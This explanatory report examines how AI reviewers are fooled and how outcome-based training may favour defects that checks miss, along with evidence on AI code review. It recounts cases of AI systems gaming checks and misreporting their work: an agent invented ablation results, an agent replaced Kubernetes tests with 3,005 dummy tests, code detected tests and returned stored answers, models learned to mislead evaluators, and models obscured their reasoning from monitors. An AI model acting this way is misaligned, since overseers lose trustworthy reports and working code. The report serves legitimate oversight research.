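*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily AI reviewers can be fooled. GPT-5 wrote papers with invented data and no real experiments, and three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each one, with no human reviewers. The team used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two pass marks. The stricter mark, 7, was chosen to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32% as closely as possible. The looser mark was 6.67, and real papers that scored at least that had an estimated 50% chance or better of being accepted by people.

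| Main method of persuasion | Pass at 7 | Pass at 6.67 | At least one model raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Only favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All of these combined | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

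The 82% that other papers quote is the highest figure in the table, and applies to one type of fabricated paper at the looser threshold. Human referees might be more suspicious of extraordinary results, so the figure doesn't predict what a conference would accept. But even at the stricter threshold, fabricated papers with very large improvements passed about twice as often as ICLR accepts real ones.

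The models sometimes flagged a problem but gave the paper a good score anyway. When o3 raised an integrity concern about a paper with very large improvements, it gave a passing score a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues then explicitly told the models to look for fabrication and tested them on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that prompted a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed at the stricter pass mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. Those figures combine real and fabricated papers, so they don't show how many more fabricated ones passed. With these instructions, o3 was the most accurate of the three models, flagging 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones.

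Newer models may do better, but neither an AI referee nor a human one can check whether an experiment took place if they see only the manuscript.

Feedback from AI referees can also lead a writing agent to invent results. Miyai and colleagues' system revises its drafts in response to AI reviews. When a review called for more ablation studies, which test a method with some of its parts removed or changed, the writing agent often invented them, and the paper's score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results wasn't enough. Giving it detailed, well-organised records of the real experiments helped more, but some fabrication remained. A separate AI referee gave a score of 6 to one of the three papers the team selected. Other papers based on the same original scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the team found more invented numbers and claims in them.

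## Whether outcome-based training favours defects that reviewers miss

Developers train many coding agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. In outcome-based training, the check scores only the final result. One worry is that this teaches agents to produce the kinds of defects that tests and reviewers miss. The argument has four premises: long work contains defects, checks miss some of them, the reward depends on what the checks detect, and training reinforces whatever earned the reward.

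These premises could support any of three easily confused conclusions. Suppose an agent has to repair the shop's order download, which breaks on certain names. It could make the program handle those names properly, or make it skip any order it can't write. With the second fix, the download would never break, but some orders would be missing.

The weakest conclusion, which follows almost directly from the premises, is that outcome-based training does not penalise undetected defects. If no test counts the orders, skipping them does not lower the reward.

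Outcome-based training can reinforce a defect by accident, but over many tasks these effects should roughly cancel unless the defect tends to accompany success. For example, an agent might repair the download correctly but copy a function it should have reused, which no outcome check records. Because the reward covers the whole run, training makes both the repair and the copying more likely. In other runs, the successful agent may reuse the function, and training then makes reuse more likely.

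The strongest conclusion, that training actively selects hidden defects, holds if skipping orders passes the tests more often than a proper repair does. Training then reinforces the defect on every task of this kind, making it more common.

### When a shortcut becomes more common

A small model shows when active selection occurs. Suppose an agent chooses between a careful method, which passes the tests with probability a, and a shortcut that leaves a hidden defect and passes with probability b. Review catches the shortcut with probability d, and never rejects careful work. An attempt earns 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, its average reward is

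J = (1 − p)a + pb(1 − d).

Training adjusts θ, the log-odds of the shortcut, where θ = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A small rise in θ increases p at the rate p(1 − p), so the average reward changes at the rate

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)[b(1 − d) − a].

Policy-gradient training, the usual family of methods, moves θ in whichever direction raises the average reward. With a learning rate η,

dθ/dt = ηp(1 − p)[b(1 − d) − a].

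The shortcut becomes more common only if the bracket is positive, which requires d < 1 − a/b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25, so review that catches more than a quarter of the shortcuts makes them rarer, even if most still get through.

A simpler form of training gives the same threshold and is easier to follow. In each round, the developer keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them, which multiplies the odds of the shortcut by b(1 − d)/a. If the agent starts by taking the shortcut 10% of the time, ten rounds have this effect:

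| Chance that review catches the shortcut | Average reward for the shortcut | Share of attempts after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 41% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.2% |

Review can also change which shortcuts survive. Suppose two shortcuts both have b = 0.8, and reviewers catch the obvious one 60% of the time and the subtle one 10% of the time. The obvious shortcut earns 0.32 on average, the careful method 0.60 and the subtle shortcut 0.72. Training removes the obvious shortcut and makes the subtle one more common. Reviewers would see fewer problems and might conclude that the agent had become more careful.

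Only review that affects the reward counts towards d. A maintainer who rejects a pull request protects the project, but the rejection affects the model only if the model's developer uses it in training. If tests alone determine the reward, d is zero and any shortcut with b above a will become more common.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), growth starts slowly when a shortcut is rare. If the model never tries the shortcut, p is zero and training can't reinforce it.

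### How length changes the result

Long work makes it more likely that a successful product still contains a defect. Suppose each part of a program has a 1% chance of a defect, and checks find half of the defects. A part is sound with probability 0.99 and shows no detected defect with probability 0.995. If the parts are independent, the chance that a program of n parts contains a defect although nobody has detected one is

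1 − (0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ.

| Parts | Programs with no detected defect | Share of those with a hidden defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 50 | 78% | 22% |
| 200 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99% |

A developer who rewards every 200-part program with no detected defect will therefore reward a defective program about 63% of the time. Many defects go unpunished, but this is not evidence that training favours them, because sound programs earn the same reward.

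Length can also favour shortcuts, because a small advantage on each part compounds. Suppose each part passes the tests 99.7% of the time with the careful method and 99.9% of the time with a shortcut. Over 20 parts, the careful method passes 94% of the time and the shortcut 98%, so reviewers need to catch the shortcut only 4% of the time to stop training from favouring it. Over 200 parts, the pass rates are 55% and 82%, and reviewers must catch the shortcut 33% of the time.

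A longer task can also make defects easier to catch, because an agent that takes the same shortcut in many places gives reviewers more chances to notice it. If it leaves ten defects and a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of finding each, the reviewer will find at least one about 65% of the time. Longer tasks are therefore most dangerous when one shortcut helps the whole program pass but leaves little for reviewers to find.

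### What the checks accept during training

Training on long tasks often uses a single outcome for the whole run. Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes Occamy-1.0, a model for office work in which one task can take hundreds of model calls. Each attempt gets one task-level result, which training applies to the model's output throughout the run. The developers hide the grader from the model and confirm that it gives low grades to attempts that do nothing or are invalid. These precautions guard against known failures, but defects that the grader doesn't measure have no effect on the reward.

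*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined how often such graders accept wrong code. In one part of the audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it succeeded on 58% on average when it could see part of the correct fix, and on 32% when it couldn't. A patch counted as a success if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on some input, so a few of these patches may be acceptable alternatives. The model was also trying to fool the tests, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary agent does so.

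The public collection SWE-smith is more relevant to training, because its creators used 5,016 agent runs to train a coding model. They kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case that the task description covered. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged 60 of these 169 patches wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong. The share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one verdict is enough, but this range is rough because no person checked the verdicts.

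Some of the wrong patches look like attempts to fit the tests. One checked for the random numbers the tests used and returned stored answers. Others left out something the tests didn't cover; in one, a login service no longer checked signatures. A model trained on either kind learns from a wrong patch labelled as a success. Rajan found lower rates in two other collections, 5.4% and 2.3%, though the methods weren't identical.

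These rates support the premise that checks accept defective work during training. They can't show whether training made such work more common, and Rajan makes no claim about that.

### Whether training makes hidden defects more common

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence from human evaluators that training selects for defects reviewers miss. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for output that people approve of, or that an automatic stand-in predicts they would. In a pilot study, people judging programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, out of an average of 34.

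Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the later programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, they were 18.3 points more likely to accept the later version's program. The later programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

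A second experiment used questions about long passages and gave evaluators three minutes for each judgement. After the answering model was trained with rewards from a model of human judgements, evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

Both results fit the strongest version of the argument, since training favoured errors that these evaluators missed. But the programs were short, the models are old, and the time limits were tight. The programming experiment also used a reward designed to imitate weak reviewing, and more thorough tests in training might have prevented much of the effect.

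Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no effect in a more controlled test of ordinary automatic checks. Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 short Python exercises, rewarding one for passing the original tests (about three per exercise) and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and three families of small models, and fixed the main analysis in advance.

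In the first family, the weaker tests accepted many programs that failed the larger set, but the share of accepted programs that did so barely rose, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On new exercises, the copy trained with weaker tests did only 0.20 percentage points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The share of accepted programs that failed the larger set did not grow in the other two families either.

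The weak tests sometimes reinforced wrong work. The model attempted each exercise eight times, and in 12–14% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the larger test set. But where right and wrong programs both passed, they earned the same reward, so training didn't favour either. In the formula, a and b are then equal, d is zero, and the shortcut doesn't become more common. The untrained models already made most of the recurring mistakes that Zhang examined.

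The two studies needn't conflict. Wen and colleagues' reward made it easy for programs that only looked right to score well, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were mostly genuine attempts at the task, with no clear advantage over correct ones. Zhang's experiment was also limited to 400 training steps, short exercises and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and it could have missed a difference of up to about 1.5 points. Zhang also cites an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker accepted the same wrong arithmetic answers every time. The results ranged from a plateau to a collapse, depending on which errors the checker accepted.

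In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) came close to testing the threshold with a more tempting shortcut. They gave a model programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests, and simulated a monitor that recognised this 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. The average reward was 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and the model's results after training broadly matched which option had the higher reward. Adding easier problems, which raises the honest success rate a, also reduced hacking. Real monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy because the model learned what they overlooked. In the small model above, d can therefore fall during training, and a shortcut that training once discouraged can become more common.

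### Deliberate exploits in long runs

The tasks in SWE-Marathon are much closer in length to real projects. Desai and colleagues counted attempted exploits and also found that agents had clearly tried to bypass the grader in 132 of the 1,300 final submissions (10.2%), none of which earned any reward. The rate varied by model, from 26% of runs with GPT-5.5 to 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.7.

One agent had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing programs across many machines. After about 25 steps, it decided that doing this honestly was infeasible. It wrote a build script that waited for the grader to restore the original tests, then emptied them and inserted 3,005 dummy tests, because the grader required at least 3,000 tests to pass. A check on the tests and tools detected the interference and gave the submission zero.

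Another agent did a lot of genuine work on a program that runs WebAssembly, a code format for web browsers. But for the part that should reject invalid files, it wrote code that recognised which test was running and returned the expected answer. This failed because the grader rebuilt the tests from the official specification before scoring.

Attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. If training penalises long runs, this difference can strengthen selection for exploits. Suppose the penalty is 0.10 for careful work and 0.02 for a shortcut. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the shortcut now becomes more common if 0.8(1 − d) − 0.02 exceeds 0.6 − 0.10, which raises the detection threshold from 0.25 to 0.35. Even without a penalty, a shortcut may fit within a time limit that an honest attempt exceeds.

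Task difficulty matters even more. If a is 0.3, which is higher than any system's success rate on these tasks, and b is still 0.8, review has to catch at least 62.5% of shortcuts to stop them from becoming more common. On a task the agent can never solve honestly, training can reinforce an exploit that has even a small chance of succeeding.

SWE-Marathon is an evaluation, though, so its runs did not train the models. If a developer did train on them, the exploits that Desai and colleagues caught would earn no reward and should become rarer. The graders succeeded partly because the team had asked agents to attack each task beforehand and had patched 12 exploits. The audit couldn't detect an exploit that left no trace in the run, such as quietly fitting the program to the visible tests. The selection argument is about hidden defects of that kind.

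If training does reinforce exploits, the harm may go beyond wasted training. Rajan cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can lead to broader misaligned behaviour. But Zhang points out that ordinary wrong programs don't involve the cheating behind that result. A missed edge case in an honest attempt is therefore weak evidence that an agent will misbehave elsewhere.

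### Better tests, rubrics and judged steps

Developers can hide the tests so that an agent can't copy the expected answers into its program. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed failures that its visible ones missed. Hiding tests lowers b, the shortcut's chance of passing, and if b falls below a, training makes the shortcut less common even without review. However, a hidden test still misses the same defects it would miss if it were visible. Because the reward depends on which programs pass, training can favour programs with those defects over many attempts, even though the agent never sees the tests.

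Better tests are also hard to write. When Rajan had an AI model write tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 with a clear result rejected the correct fix. In one run, an AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair. SWE-bench Pro V2, released after engineers spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark, still accepted an exploit on 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled.

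Targeted repair works better once someone has identified the defect. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith runs and, for 290 of them, produced a test that accepts the reference fix and rejects the wrong one. Developers can use these tests in the next round of training, but the tests cover only defects already noticed.

Quality rubrics could cover faults that tests don't. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as readable code and no needless duplication, that an AI judge scores. But if the judge has a bias, the model may learn to exploit that too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such biases into a judge. They trained a small model on instruction-following and health questions, and added 0.5 to the score of any answer with an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

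In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Its total score rose while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The bonus made selection likely once the model had found the feature, so the more interesting result is how long that took. For each feature, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. Above 1 means that the feature appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones. On the instruction-following questions, the results were:

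| Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

This fits the idea that training first reinforces a feature by accident and then actively selects for it. Features that happened to accompany good answers spread early, which gave the model more chances to collect the bonus. In the two settings without exploitation, Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time. These tasks show how a rubric can fail, but because none of them involved code, they don't show how often a good code-quality rubric would.

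In process-based training, a judge scores individual steps or methods as well as the result. A judge who read the shop agent's run could mark down the decision to skip orders even if the finished program passed. Suppose ordinary review catches 10% of such shortcuts and the judge catches 20% of the rest. Together they catch 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, which is just above the 25% threshold, so a weak extra check can reverse the direction of training.

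The extra check can also do harm if it rejects unfamiliar but sound methods. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of careful runs, a falls from 0.60 to 0.54 and the threshold rises to 32.5%. The combined detection rate of 28% is then below the threshold, so the shortcut becomes more common again.

Agents may also learn to hide what they are doing. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues studied monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Desai and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that such monitoring catches reward hacks that outcome checks miss, but becomes less reliable when training optimises against it. Wong and colleagues add that penalising the hacks a monitor finds may not stop them and may lead the model to obscure its reasoning. Judging an agent's actions, such as which tests it changed, gives it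 less opportunity to hide misbehaviour than judging its explanations, but a judge can still miss a harmful step that looks routine.

### Faulty tasks and habits that carry over

Some exploits result more from faulty tasks than from weak review. If the tests reject every correct solution, an agent can earn a reward only with an incorrect one. Suppose a quarter of training tasks have this fault but still accept the shortcut. The careful method's average success rate would then fall from 0.60 to 0.45, and review would have to catch 44% of shortcuts instead of 25%. Repairing those tasks would reduce the pressure to cheat even if review did not improve.

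Faulty tasks also inflate counts of bad behaviour. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's first AI reviewer judged harmless, the agent's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference fix did. In Zhang's main audit, only about 48% of the accepted programs that failed the larger test set were definitely wrong. Others failed because of faults in the extra tests, inputs that broke the exercise's rules, or time limits. But faulty tasks don't explain every exploit, because a person had written a working solution for every SWE-Marathon task, including the Kubernetes rewrite that the agent had called infeasible.

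A more hopeful objection is that good habits carry over from tasks with strong checks to tasks with weak ones. The formula covers one kind of task, but a model learns from many. Suppose review catches a shortcut 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. If the model can't tell the two halves apart, the average detection rate of 30% is above the threshold, so the shortcut becomes rarer on both halves, including the half where review never catches it.

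If a model can tell which tasks have strong checks and which have weak ones, it may learn to be careful only where the checks are strong. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were looking for information about how the scorer worked, so at least some agents consider what a check can detect. Developers can make strongly checked tasks harder to identify by varying the checks at random and using strong ones on tasks that look like ordinary work. Spreading the training review budget unpredictably over many kinds of task may therefore do more good than concentrating it on the most suspicious kind.

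### The missing experiment on long tasks

An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same long projects, rewarding one for passing ordinary tests and the other for passing much stronger checks. Reviewers would then look for defects in the programs without knowing which copy wrote each one. If outcome-based training favours defects that reviewers miss, the copy trained with ordinary tests should leave more hidden defects, and reviewers should find a smaller share of its defects. A higher number of defects alone could mean only that this copy is a weaker programmer.

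None of the experiments above does this. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators but short problems, Zhang used small models and no human evaluators, and Desai and colleagues used long projects but did not train on them. Rajan audited real training data but did not compare models trained with and without the wrong fixes.

Planted defects make ordinary review experiments practical, but they wouldn't work here because the experiment must study the defects the model produces by itself. Experts would have to search every program thoroughly to establish what the ordinary reviewers could have found. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of defects reviewers find would take nearly 400 known defects from each copy. At five defects per program, that means about 80 programs from each. If each search took one working day, the experts would need about 160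 working days before the ordinary reviewers could begin, and the experts would still miss some defects.

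## AI reviewers as an aid to human reviewers

An AI reviewer can read changes that people would otherwise skip. At the company He and colleagues studied, an AI reviewer was commenting on most pull requests by April 2026. Whether this reduces escaped defects depends on how many defects the AI reviewer finds that people miss, and on whether people search less carefully once they have its report.

### How Anthropic's Code Review works

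Code Review, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026, starts when someone opens a pull request. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel. The system then checks the reported bugs to filter out false alarms, ranks the rest by severity, and posts a summary and comments beside the affected lines. It can't approve the change, so a person still decides whether to. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25.

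Suppose the system reviews the fix to the shop's order download. One agent reports that a quotation mark in a name will break the file, and another reports that an empty order will crash the program. The checking step drops the second report because an earlier line already excludes empty orders. The programmer sees only the first report and decides what to do about it.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This figure counts pull requests with comments, not defects found, so a review that reports one of ten defects raises it as much as a review that reports all ten. Anthropic, which sells the product, also says that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but engineers may ignore wrong findings without marking them.

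The system reports an average of 7.5 issues on changes of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of under 50 lines. Per 1,000 lines, that is fewer than 7.5 issues on the large changes and more than 10 on the small ones. Human reviewers at Cisco also found fewer issues per line in larger changes. These declines don't establish that the system or the human reviewers detected a smaller share of the issues in larger changes.

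### Recall, precision and the cost of false alarms

Researchers who test AI reviewers usually call the detection rate recall. Precision is the share of a reviewer's reports that describe real defects. A reviewer can often raise its recall by reporting more doubtful cases, which lowers its precision. Suppose two AI reviewers examine code with 20 defects, and a person needs ten minutes to check each report:

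| | Cautious reviewer | Talkative reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10 | 60 |
| Real defects among them | 8 | 14 |
| Recall | 40% | 70% |
| Precision | 80% | 23% |
| Time to check all reports | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours |

The talkative reviewer finds six more defects, but each requires an extra 83 minutes of checking. That time may be well spent on a payment system and wasted on an internal tool. If the person has only 1 hour 40 minutes and reads the talkative reviewer's reports in random order, they will confirm two or three defects instead of eight. Ranking the reports well therefore matters almost as much as finding the defects.

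### From CriticGPT to current review agents

False alarms were already a problem with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to criticise AI-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts that CriticGPT caught more bugs than people working without help and found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, and did so more often when working alone than when teamed with a person. In Code Review, an automatic checking step now does part of the filtering that people did in those teams.

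Current agents have much higher recall than those of early 2026. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the merge, and people found the other half afterwards. Each agent reviewed the original change without being told that it contained a bug, and succeeded if the bug was among its five most important findings. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%.

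Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure matters more to a team that already reviews its code. The human reviewers had caught 50% of the bugs, so together they and the agent found 82.1% (50% + 0.642 × 50%). If their misses had been independent, the total would have been about 86%.

The human rate of 50% comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how well people review. The benchmark also excludes bugs that nobody has found, and it doesn't measure precision. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and the five or so that didn't match the known bug could be right or wrong.

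Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large company codebases, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Larger changes were also harder for agents, as they are for people. Across all runs, the agents opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time but correctly identified the bug only 56.2% of the time.

### What developers do with the suggestions

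Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. The gap was nearly as wide for suggestions about defects alone.

Agents made so many more suggestions, however, that the number adopted was about the same:

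| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted (approximate) | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Not adopted (approximate) | 73,400 | 11,200 |

The main drawback was thus the much larger number of suggestions that somebody had to consider or ignore. The adoption rate doesn't measure precision, though. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions, 28.7% were incorrect, but for another 24% the developer had fixed the code in a different way, so the agent may have identified a real problem. The sample came only from conversations in which somebody had replied, whereas at least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended with the agent's first comment.

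Adopted AI suggestions also made the code slightly more complex. They raised a file's total cyclomatic complexity by an average of 0.044, while adopted human suggestions lowered it by 0.063. AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines, compared with 0.09 for human ones. These differences are tiny for a single suggestion but could add up in a project that accepts thousands. Some of the extra complexity may be necessary, since handling a missing value takes another branch.

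*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, Mining Software Repositories conference, 2026) studied reviews of agent-written pull requests. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only AI reviewers commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people commented on. This doesn't show that AI review caused the lower merge rate, because maintainers may not comment on pull requests that don't interest them.

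The study also calculated a signal-to-noise measure for the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects had closed without merging. It counted a comment as signal if it dealt with matters such as crashes, security or performance, which the researchers identified mainly by keywords. In 60% of these pull requests, less than 30% of the comments were signal. Keywords can miss a useful comment, such as one that points out a wrong total. There is also no equivalent figure for merged pull requests, so the result can't show that noise led projects to abandon the unmerged ones.

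### Why similar reviewers miss the same defects

An AI reviewer often reads code that a similar model wrote. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 872 of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a reviewer shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code and, without a separate specification, can only compare the code with itself.

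Suppose two reviewers each find a share r of the defects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same defects. The share that both miss is

(1 − r)² + ρr(1 − r).

With 100 defects and r = 0.6, the first reviewer leaves 40, and the value of the second depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Found by the second reviewer only | Missed by both |
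|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 37.6 |

The second reviewer is equally good in every row. A team that assumed independence would expect 16 escapes, but at a correlation of 0.9 it would have more than twice as many.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models' errors are correlated, and that the correlation is higher among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match a third of the time.

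*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by the same model in a new session found 56 errors. A second review by that model added only 8, while a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead added 29, for a total of 85. The two models would have found about 96 errors if their misses had been independent, so even different models missed the same errors more often than chance predicts.

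GPT-5.4 may have added more because it was a better reviewer as well as a different one. It found 64 errors by itself, and pairing it with Claude was not significantly better than using it twice. Song also relied on an automatic matcher that nobody had checked by hand, and chose one of the more favourable pairs of runs for the main comparison.

Other results give less support to mixing models. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised recall from 57.3% to 60.8%, while combining reviews by three different models raised it to 59.8%. Asking a single model for a more comprehensive review raised it to 62.7% at about the same cost as before. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that a second model mostly repeated the first one's findings and added false alarms. All five models found something in 55 of its 150 code samples, and none found anything in 19.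 If the models were equally good and independent, all five succeeding on 55 samples would imply that all five failed on almost none.

Some errors seem to be hard for every model. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings. The best caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. If their misses had been independent, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the paper reported every measure. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

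Different models can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition in the code did not do what was described in the change's description and a code comment, but every model that Yang and colleagues examined on that task accepted the code. A person could make that mistake too, unless they ran the code or already knew how it should behave.

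### Whether people search less after an AI review

A controlled experiment suggests that an AI review can narrow what human reviewers look at without saving them time. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted faults, starting from a GPT-4 review for some programs and working without help for others.

The GPT-4 reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted faults. Developers who started from these reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers without help. If an unaided search and the AI review had found faults independently, together they would have found roughly 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58).

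The shortfall may have arisen because GPT-4 found mostly faults that people would have found anyway, or because people stopped searching elsewhere. The second reason probably played a part, because developers with the AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those without help. They kept most of GPT-4's findings and reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

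In a third condition, developers received a review that they believed an AI had written and that identified every planted fault. They usually kept all of its findings but still took about as long as the other developers, because they had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has finished their own. This keeps the two searches for faults separate, but it can't shorten the person's search.

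GPT-4 is far weaker than current review agents, and the programs had at most 528 lines. A better AI reviewer could leave fewer faults for people to miss, but people might also trust it more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of this kind of reliance on AI-written pull requests. Practitioners' views collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggest that people who review less closely gradually lose the skill to do it.

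### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial of AI review took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, and many participants liked the results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, at less than $1 per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its draft. The AI reviews did not include scores or replace human reviewers.

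In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantage was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. Participants rated the AI reviews worse on the other three criteria, which were overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

These ratings are opinions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors also gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and an author may resent a human reviewer who recommended rejection. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them.

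A test with planted errors gives firmer evidence that the system can find faults. The system detected 64% of 783 errors inserted into published papers, while the same kind of model given a single prompt detected 43%. No human reviewers took the test, so it doesn't show whether the system detects more errors than they do.

The survey suggests that AI and human reviewers notice different things. Among reviewers and senior researchers, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. This is some evidence that they didn't rely on it blindly, but people can be poor judges of what influenced them, as Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order suggests. Every paper that entered full review at AAAI-26 received an AI review,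 so there was no comparison group to show whether human reviewers would have searched more widely without one.

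## Making agent work easier for people to review

AI reviewers help people search a finished change. A team can also ask the agent to hand over work that leaves people less to search and lets them check more of what they read.

### Small and stacked changes

An agent can submit a large job as a stack, a series of small pull requests in which each builds on the one before. The reviewer approves them in order and considers only one purpose at a time. But according to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and excessive size was among the top three reasons for rejection.

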